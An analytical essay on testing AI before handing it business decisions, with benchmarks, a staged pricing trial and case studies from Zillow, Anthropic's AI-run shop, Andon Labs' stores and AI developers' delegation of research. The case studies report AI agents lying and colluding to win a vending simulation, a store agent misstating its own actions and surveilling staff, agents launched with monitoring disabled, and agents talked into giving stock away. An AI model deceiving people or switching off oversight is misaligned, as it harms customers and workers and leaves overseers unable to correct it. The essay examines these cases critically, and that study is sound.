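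Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each try would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. But the strict measure can show larger gaps between models that score similarly on single tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

About half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only on some tries. Asking several times and taking the most common answer could reduce the inconsistent errors but not the consistent ones. A firm also couldn't find the weak spots by testing one example of each kind of enquiry, because among the 12 best models, failures in a set of four questions were usually confined to one question, and the model got the other three right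 every time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. If the pump firm's customers send scanned drawings or handwritten orders, an AI that prices typed enquiries correctly could still read 20 pumps as 200.

These results don't establish that AI is less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, removed those that too many people got wrong, and didn't ask anyone the same question more than once. In the final test, individual people got 91% of the easy questions right. People and models also tended to fail at different tasks. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak.

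The pump firm could borrow the method, because testing for consistency doesn't require knowing the right price. It could take 50 old enquiries, write three variants of each with changes that shouldn't affect the price, and have AI quote four times on the original and on each variant. If the 16 quotes for one enquiry ranged from $440 to $490, at least some of them would have to be wrong. However, an AI that quoted $440 every time would pass the test even if the right price was $490.

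### Benchmarks of judgement

Firms that can't run their own tests may rely on published ones. These compare different things, and an AI can do well on one and badly on another.

Unlike TASTE, which measures agreement with experts, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the results of participants' decisions. It tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. Each participant decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard to beat. The final score came from data the participants had not seen.

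On TasteVal, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the human standard at about a thirtieth of the cost. The human standard took 2.3 times as much computing time, though with only eight problems the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Models in the same period did worse than researchers on TASTE, and one likely reason is that the two tests reward different skills. In TasteVal, a model could try something, see the result and try again, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose problems with quick feedback. In TASTE, a model had to judge a proposal before anyone had tried it.

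Some pricing problems are closer to those in TasteVal, such as when an online shop can change a price every day and watch sales. A supplier bidding once for a five-year contract faces a problem closer to those in TASTE, so TasteVal's results should give it little reassurance.

Estimates of how fast AI is improving depend on the measure, even within one test. The leading models' performance in TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when judged by computing time, but about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up, when judged by the quality of their final results.

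OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals on quality, speed and cost. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and an automated grader. The main score is the share of tasks on which a judge who doesn't know who produced which piece of work rates AI's at least as good as the professional's. Ties count in AI's favour, so a model could score 100% without ever doing better than the professional.

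Researchers were still using GDPval in late 2026, sometimes with AI as the judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a Gemini model to compare the two versions of each task, such as a profit-and-loss statement for a concert tour. It also compared the Gemini model's verdicts with those of two other AI judges. Any two of the three agreed on only 72% to 77% of comparisons, so the judge itself was a considerable source of uncertainty.

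GDPval shows whether a finished piece of work looks good to a judge, which is close to what a client sees when an accountant delivers a report. It doesn't measure what happens afterwards. If the pump firm ran such a comparison on its quotes, it might learn that AI writes clearer letters and explains the delivery terms better, but the judge couldn't tell whether $455 was the right price.

### Results expire

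Test results apply to a particular model, and suppliers replace models quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published the results in November. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out between those dates. They had used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to develop the questions, but before they could test that model, Google retired it and redirected requests to its successor. A firm that had approved Gemini 3.5 Flash for a decision would then have had the successor making that decision.

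New versions are often better. Claude Fable 5.1 had a 50% chance of getting every answer in a set right, and Fable 5.2 had a 74% chance. But switching models can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as how a model responds to a rival's price cut. In Lee's simulated markets, a firm that replaced one supplier's model with another's could have made the whole market more or less competitive.

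A model's settings matter as much as its version. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strict measure fell from 68% to 35% when Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning it did. Since reasoning costs money, a firm might reduce it after a successful trial without realising that the change invalidates the trial's result.

The shortage of cases is a bigger problem because AI models are replaced so quickly. A six-year test can't show whether to trust a model that will be gone in six months. A failed test result also goes out of date, so a firm that rejected AI for a decision in early 2026 shouldn't still be relying on that result at the end of the year.

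Some of the evidence about the old model can carry over to the new one. The firm can run both on the same 1,000 stored enquiries and compare their quotes. If the quotes differ by more than $2 on only 80 enquiries, most of what the firm learned about the old model's prices probably still applies, and it can concentrate new tests on orders like those 80. The firm would have to start again if the models differed on most orders, or if its customers or rivals had changed.

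### A staged test for a price quote

No single test deals with all these problems, but the pump firm can run several in order of risk.

A firm would start by having the AI price last year's enquiries using only what the manager knew at the time. The firm then looks for quotes below cost, misread quantities and prices that change when an enquiry is reworded. This costs little and exposes no customers to mistakes. The firm has to remove later emails and invoices from the files first, since an AI that can see what the customer eventually paid will seem to have better judgement than it does. In TasteVal, the most common form of cheating was training on data that participants were supposed to use only for checking their work. Old quotes can rule out a bad system, but they can't show that a good one would earn more, because the firm doesn't know how customers would have responded to the AI's prices.

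Next the firm would have AI price each new enquiry as it arrives, without anyone acting on the figure. AI can't have seen the outcome, because there isn't one yet. The firm would also find out how AI copes with incomplete enquiries, new products and a sudden rise in the price of steel. The manager should send her own price before seeing AI's, because otherwise AI's may influence hers and make the two seem to agree more than they really do. The firm still wouldn't learn how customers respond to AI's prices.

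For that, the firm has to use AI on real customers, chosen at random and within limits. It might keep the earlier limits of $440 to $500 on orders below $100,000, and flip a coin to assign each customer to AI or the manager. Assigning customers is better than assigning individual quotes, because a buyer who gets $445 on Monday and $490 on Thursday will complain, and because the firm can then see which group comes back more often. The manager's quotes in the trial should have the same limits, so that neither side gains from having more freedom.

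The sample-size formula works for profit if the firm replaces *p*(1 − *p*) with the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If profit per quote has a standard deviation of $4,000 and the firm wants to detect a difference of $400, it needs 1,600 quotes per group, or about four months of quotes in total. It will need more if a few customers place most of the orders, because quotes to the same customer aren't independent. The firm should choose the length of the trial and the result it requires in advance, because people who check the results daily tend to end the trial when they like the results.

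Only this stage measures the effects of AI's prices, and it covers only the orders, prices and months in the trial. Because the floor prevents a $45 quote, the firm doesn't have to wait for 30,000 quotes to rule one out. But a trial can't show how AI would price a $2 million order it never received, or what will happen once rivals adopt AI. The firm could reduce that last risk by copying the arrangement that led to competitive prices in the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, in which the model saw a summary of its own profits. That arrangement differed from the others in several ways, however, so the summary may not be what led to competitive prices.

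If the trial goes well, AI can take over most of these quotes, but the firm should leave a random 5% of customers with the manager for as long as AI has the job. At 10,000 quotes a year, she would price about 500, enough to detect a difference of roughly $500 per quote over a year. That would reveal a serious decline but not a slow one. Pricing these quotes would also keep her in practice and give the firm a baseline for comparison when the supplier changes the model. The firm would also track how many customers return, whether its prices and its rivals' are rising together, and how often AI quotes exactly at the floor or ceiling. Frequent quotes at a limit suggest that the limit is setting the price instead of AI's judgement, and the firm should find out why before moving it.

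## Companies that have handed decisions to AI, and what they keep back

Few companies have published anything like the staged trial described for the pump manufacturer. More often, a company gives AI authority over something, and the company or a journalist later describes what happened. Journalists tend to report strange failures and companies tend to report successes, so these accounts can't show how often delegation works. But they can show what problems arose that nobody had planned for, and which decisions companies left with people when they were free to choose.

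### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018, planning to renovate and resell them within months. Software forecast what each home would sell for, and Zillow based its cash offer on the forecast. In February 2021, it began using its published online estimate as the opening offer on some homes.

Zillow owned 3,142 homes at the end of June 2021 and 9,790 at the end of September. By then it expected to sell many of them for less than it had paid. In November it wrote down their value by $304 million, or about $31,000 per home, and announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. The business lost $881 million that year.

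Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, blamed forecasting, saying home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. But employees told the *Wall Street Journal* and *Business Insider* that executives had worried about falling behind a rival, Opendoor, and started a drive to buy more homes, known internally as Project Ketchup. They said managers added to the prices the software produced, and the company's own pricing experts had less say. Shareholders who sued Zillow made similar allegations, which the company contested.

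If the software was at fault, Zillow delegated too much to it, but if the managers were at fault, the case looks more like Zara's, where people with a target in mind departed from an algorithm's prices. Zillow could settle much of the dispute by comparing the software's valuation, the offer and the sale price for each home. If the software valued a home at $400,000, managers raised the offer to $415,000, and the home sold for $385,000, half of the $30,000 loss would come from the forecast and half from the managers. Zillow doesn't seem to have published that comparison.

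Opendoor's results make it hard to blame pricing software in general. Opendoor also relied on software, and it bought more homes than Zillow that quarter without a comparable write-down. But a year later, after mortgage rates had risen sharply, it lost more than $900 million in a single quarter.

Home-buying companies can also overpay when their software's forecasts are right on average. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and the software values half of them at $420,000 and half at $380,000. A test on all 100 homes would find no bias. But owners know their homes well, so 60% of those with a high offer accept, compared with 20% of those with a low one. The company buys 30 homes at $420,000 and 10 at $380,000, and so pays $10,000 too much on average.

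Zillow needed a limit on its total purchases, such as a cap on how many homes it could own before it had resold enough to check its forecasts. A price limit on each home would not have protected it from buying thousands of homes on the same mistaken forecast. People, not software, had decided how fast the business should grow.

### An AI-run shop in an office

For about a month in spring 2025, an AI agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices and answered customers on the office's messaging system, while Andon's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

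The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's largest loss came from buying cubes to sell for less than Claudius had paid. Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

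A human shopkeeper would probably have avoided most of these mistakes, though nobody ran the same shop for comparison. The customers were also unusual, since many enjoyed trying to trick the AI. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could fix many of its faults.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes those changes in its account of the second phase. Claudius moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and compare suppliers in a web browser. It had to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting either. The prices it quoted were higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely stopped, and the business expanded to New York and London, although it still couldn't reliably make a profit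 on its most popular items.

Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of its most effective changes. The improvement shows that a failing AI shop can recover. But Anthropic made several changes at once, and employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, named Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Limiting only discounts therefore let the shop lose money through refunds and credits instead. The pump firm would have the same problem if it set a price floor of $440 but let its AI grant free delivery and refunds.

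The AI manager was a poor check on Claudius partly because both ran on the same model and missed the same problems. When an employee proposed fixing a price now for onions to be bought in January, both AIs were ready to agree. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

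Throughout the second phase, Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to check each purchase. This limited what the shop could lose on stock, but it didn't stop Claudius from giving the stock away. When Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop, they talked Claudius into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The reporters set out to exploit the shop, so their test doesn't show how it would do with ordinary customers. But a firm whose AI negotiates with the public should expect some customers to try the same thing.

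Newer models do better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run an imaginary vending business for a simulated year and ranks them by the money they have at the end. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came next with about $11,200, slightly more than the older Claude Opus 4.7's $10,900.

An AI can earn a high score through conduct that a firm would forbid. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a summary of a July TechCrunch report that Opus 5 had lied and colluded its way to the top of the ranking. Claudius had lost money by being too generous, but a year later the worry was that a model had made money by deceiving people. A firm that widened its AI's authority whenever profit rose would have rewarded the deception.

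### Shops with human employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an AI agent called Luna. The company gave it a reported $100,000 and a three-year lease (Resident, *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules*, 2026). Luna chooses the products and sets the prices (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It also handles hiring and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

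Andon kept back part of the decision over people's jobs. Luna recruited two full-time workers, but Andon employs them and guarantees their pay. At the launch, the company said that nobody's livelihood depended on "an AI's judgment alone", then added "For now" (Fortune (2026)). The protection could therefore change, and Andon didn't say what would have to happen first.

The protection mattered in August, when newspapers reported that an AI had fired a human for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna acted only after being reminded of a policy it had written itself. Luna had issued repeated warnings before it recommended dismissal. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey,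 2026).

So Luna could only recommend a dismissal, which people then had to approve. Someone also had to prompt it about its own rules, which gave people influence over when it considered dismissing someone. California's SB 947 will require a similar human check from July 2027.

This was an easy case for a human reviewer, because most managers would probably dismiss somebody who was late for three shifts in four without a good reason. It doesn't show whether Andon would overrule Luna in a harder case, such as the warehouse worker with a dying father. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) reports that some advocates saw the dismissal as a warning about "robo-bosses". A greater worry is that Andon may start approving Luna's decisions out of habit once Luna has been right a few times.

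Luna has made worse mistakes. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists Luna's false statements about what it had done in the shop, its surveillance of employees and its attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. A price floor and ceiling would not have prevented any of these. A firm that gives AI a manager's job would need separate rules about what the AI may record and whom it may contact.

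By September the shop was losing money, though its staff were content (Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*). A reporter from the news site SFGate who visited found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Many new boutiques with human managers also lose money in their first five months, so the loss alone is weak evidence against Luna. The shop may also benefit Andon beyond its sales. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls it a marketing tool with no other clear purpose.

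Publicity also makes good results hard to interpret. Andon gave another agent, Mona, a lease, a budget and full authority to operate a café in Stockholm. Two weeks later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Some of the customers presumably came to see a café run by AI, and a second such café on the same street would attract fewer people for that reason.

Mona made ordering mistakes that any cook would notice. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. They could spot these mistakes because they saw what was delivered, but a badly judged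 rent negotiation or insurance policy would be harder to notice.

### Skyfall's plan for an AI chief executive

Skyfall AI, a start-up founded by former Microsoft AI executives, announced a more ambitious trial in July 2026. It plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and hand control of it to Skyfall's AI. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the AI would make decisions about pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026) also lists hiring. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes.

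Skyfall seems to have reserved tasks for people according to whether the law or the banks require a person to do them. It left the AI the decisions that need the most judgement, such as whom to hire or whether to drop a product. For example, a person would sign a tax return based entirely on the AI's decisions.

Skyfall aims to double the business's revenue within six months and has promised to publish the results, including any failures. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The six months would not end before January 2027, even if Skyfall had bought a company on the day of its announcement.

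Revenue is a poor test of whether AI can run a company. An AI could double monthly sales from $50,000 to $100,000 by spending an extra $80,000 on advertising each month, or by selling products below cost, as Claudius did. Skyfall would learn more if it measured profit and how many customers stayed, and if it bought two similar businesses and had its AI run one and a human manager run the other. One success would still be weak evidence, because Skyfall sells the technology and is choosing a business it expects its AI to improve.

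In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, gave an AI program called Tang Yu the title of rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The title is weak evidence of how much authority the program had. That depends on which of its choices took effect without a person's approval.

### Decision rights at AI developers

AI developers have delegated far more skilled work than the shops have. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026, it reported that Claude had led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

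凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. In July 2026, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then rated AI's role on Epoch AI's proposed scale, from no involvement to full autonomy. No measured part of the work reached full autonomy.

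AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise it, correct its course and approve what it produces. The 26% therefore doesn't measure what share of decisions Anthropic has delegated. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a model is slow and approve the solution it proposes. Claude leads that task but only recommends the final change, although it makes many smaller choices that nobody approves, such as which explanation to test first.

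Small rating errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. But Claude did the rating, and it might consistently overstate or understate its own role. Anthropic might also prefer a high number to impress investors, or a low one to reassure regulators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside it and monitor such figures, which would make the numbers more credible.

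People look at very little of what the agents do. In August, Anthropic's automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, according to 凤凰网. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 records a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Software has mostly replaced people in approving routine actions, which is faster, but the software may miss the same things as the agents it monitors.

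Companies still leave major decisions to people. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between setting the direction of research and authorising steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse consequences if they turned out to be wrong. People still set the broad direction, although in one Anthropic project that was their only meaningful contribution, because agents designed every experiment. Senior people, such as chief executives and safety committees, still give the authorisation.

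No developer has published a list of the decisions that it will keep for people however capable AI becomes. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering a requirement for people to review and approve "certain decisions", but it hasn't said which. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a list could include:

- approving an expensive training run, or scaling up experiments
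- releasing a model, whether inside the company or to the public
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- approving, delaying or pausing work on the basis of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model
- shutting down agents or training runs

Weakening oversight is probably the most important decision to reserve for people, because an agent that could switch off its own monitoring could then make other reserved decisions without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's catalogue of AI research tasks includes deciding which experiment to run next and what to include in the main model, but not whether to relax monitoring. OpenAI has disclosed that agents there have already launched other agents with monitoring disabled.

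Requiring a person to decide makes less sense for shutting down an agent. If an agent starts attacking another company's computers at night, the developer would want software to stop it at once. A better rule would let AI stop the agent but require a person to restart it, much as a delivery platform might let AI suspend a driver for a few hours.

Pistillo and colleagues want governments to make developers disclose their lists of reserved decisions and every case in which an agent made one of those decisions anyway. They work for Apollo Research, which tests AI developers' monitoring systems, so they may have an interest in more scrutiny. Their proposal is still modest, because it would let companies choose which decisions to reserve, and a company that reserved none would only have to disclose that.

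Companies face pressure not to keep a list of decisions reserved for people, because waiting for people slows the work. Anthropic has found that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person. A ten-hour session would therefore have eight hours of waiting and two of work. A model that works twice as fast would cut the session to nine hours, while halving the wait would cut it to six. With the faster model, waiting makes up 89% of the session, so human approval looks like a bigger delay each time AI improves.

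That calculation overstates the delay to the company as a whole, because other agents keep working while one waits, and agents sometimes wait for instructions rather than approval. A person who takes a day to approve a three-month training run delays it by about 1%. The pressure to drop approvals is strongest for the frequent small ones, which developers have mostly given up already. It is weaker for the rare decisions on the proposed list, though a company that believes a few weeks' lead could become permanent may resent even a day's delay.

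### What other companies say they reserve

For MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed 27 executives in 2025 and 2026 about how their companies divide decisions between people and AI. The executives worked at nine large companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law, and most were in charge of technology, data, strategy or governance. MIT CISR's member companies, which include banks, insurers and consultancies that use or sell AI, pay for the centre's research.

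The researchers sort decisions by *ambiguity* (how far the data leave the answer open) and *risk* (how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to reverse). The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than 50 AI agents in early 2026.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Automate: sorting customers into groups for marketing | Automate within strict limits, with people handling exceptions: upgrading a customer's plan |
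| **High ambiguity** | Let people and AI experiment together: ideas for a campaign | People decide, with AI's analysis: balancing demand and capacity in the network |

Under the grid, people keep high-risk decisions only when they are also ambiguous, which fits the economic argument that high stakes alone don't justify a ban. A better reason for caution is that a firm can seldom tell whether AI's choice in such decisions was right, so it has little evidence on which to base a case-by-case limit.

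However, neither side of the grid measures how well AI performs compared with people. If AI became twice as good at balancing the network, the decision would stay in the same box. The grid can help a firm decide where to be careful, but the firm needs other evidence to decide when to change a limit. The grid also treats decisions one at a time. Each house purchase was a small risk for Zillow, but buying thousands of houses based on one forecast was a large one.

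One NZ has a rule that it can never get a customer's price wrong, and it uses the rule to decide which customer conversations AI may handle alone. The rule forbids a mistake without specifying who must make the decision, so it isn't a fixed prohibition on delegating to AI. Human staff can misquote prices too, and no trial, however long, could prove that an AI never will.

The rule still works for a phone company because its prices come from a published list. An agent can look up a plan's price in a database instead of composing an answer, and software can check the agent's price against the database before the customer sees it. The pump firm couldn't adopt the rule for its negotiated quotes, because nobody knows whether $455 or $460 is the right price. It could adopt a version for arithmetic, so that 200 pumps at $455 always come to $91,000.

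One NZ also requires a named manager to answer for each agent. The chief financial officer answered for an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance specialist dealt with it day to day. This resembles the duty that the accountability argument supports, but it works only if the chief financial officer knows enough about the agent to stop it in time.

These accounts come from executives describing their own programmes, and One NZ approved the material about itself. The company reports that its agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, but an agent can mark a question as resolved when the customer has given up. The researchers predict that firms which divide decisions well will do better, but they didn't compare firms that use the grid with firms that don't.

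Most of the AI that companies acknowledge using at board level gives advice. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent in the boardroom. According to Birchall, its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, analyse issues before meetings and reduce bias. Unlike SKAI in Kazakhstan, the agent has no vote.

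AI can settle a board's decision without having a vote. Birchall reports that some boards have used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. If eight directors are split evenly and agree to follow the AI's view, the AI has decided the matter, although the minutes will record only human votes. Using AI to argue against a proposal is safer, because it gives the directors more to think about but still leaves them to choose. At one company that often buys others, a director asks AI to make the case against every deal.

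In the Board Intelligence survey, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should keep. This is weak evidence about actual limits, because a board reviewing the question may not have reserved any decisions, and other boards may have settled it years ago or never thought about it. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, so it benefits if directors feel they are behind. But its chief executive, Pippa Begg, told Birchall that giving AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

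The public may be warier than boards of handing executive jobs to algorithms. Sandle (2026), in *Who should lead in the age of AI?*, reports that Canadians remain cautious about it. He expects people to accept AI that improves executives' decisions, but thinks that if a company replaced its executives altogether, the damage to its reputation could outweigh the savings. This is a commercial reason to keep a human in charge, separate from whether the AI would decide badly, and it would weaken if customers got used to companies run by AI.

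### Which limits moved and which held

Companies have mostly handed AI decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the price of a snack or the design of an experiment. They have tended to let only humans spend money, employ people, sign contracts and release products. In several of these cases, someone outside the company requires a human. For example, a bank may insist that a person open the account, or a court may need an employer it can identify. These limits will probably last as long as outsiders insist on them, however good AI becomes, but a human signature may be enough to satisfy them.

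Measured performance explains fewer of the changes than one might expect. It explains Zillow's retreat, since the losses ended the business. One NZ also says it introduces agents to small groups of customers and checks the results before expanding, though it hasn't published the error rates it accepts. But Andon progressed from a fridge to a boutique to a café, and in September, while the boutique was losing money, it announced that it would open its platform to others. Andon runs the shops partly to discover how AI fails, so losses don't count against continuing, as they would for a company that needed the shop to pay its rent.

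Some limits on AI are already loosening in the part of the grid where people are supposed to decide. One NZ's managers lead decisions about its network, but the company has steadily let its network agents act on more of their own conclusions. Its marketing teams are developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish, which MIT CISR counts as a move from low risk to high. Each step may be sensible, but after enough of them, the people who nominally lead a decision will have little left to decide.

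The limits that held have been tested only briefly. Andon has employed people under an AI manager for less than a year, and AI led almost none of Anthropic's research as recently as February. None of these companies seems to have said what result would persuade it to let AI make a decision it now reserves for people. So Andon's workers can't tell whether "for now" means until AI judges staff better than people do, or only until the human check becomes inconvenient.
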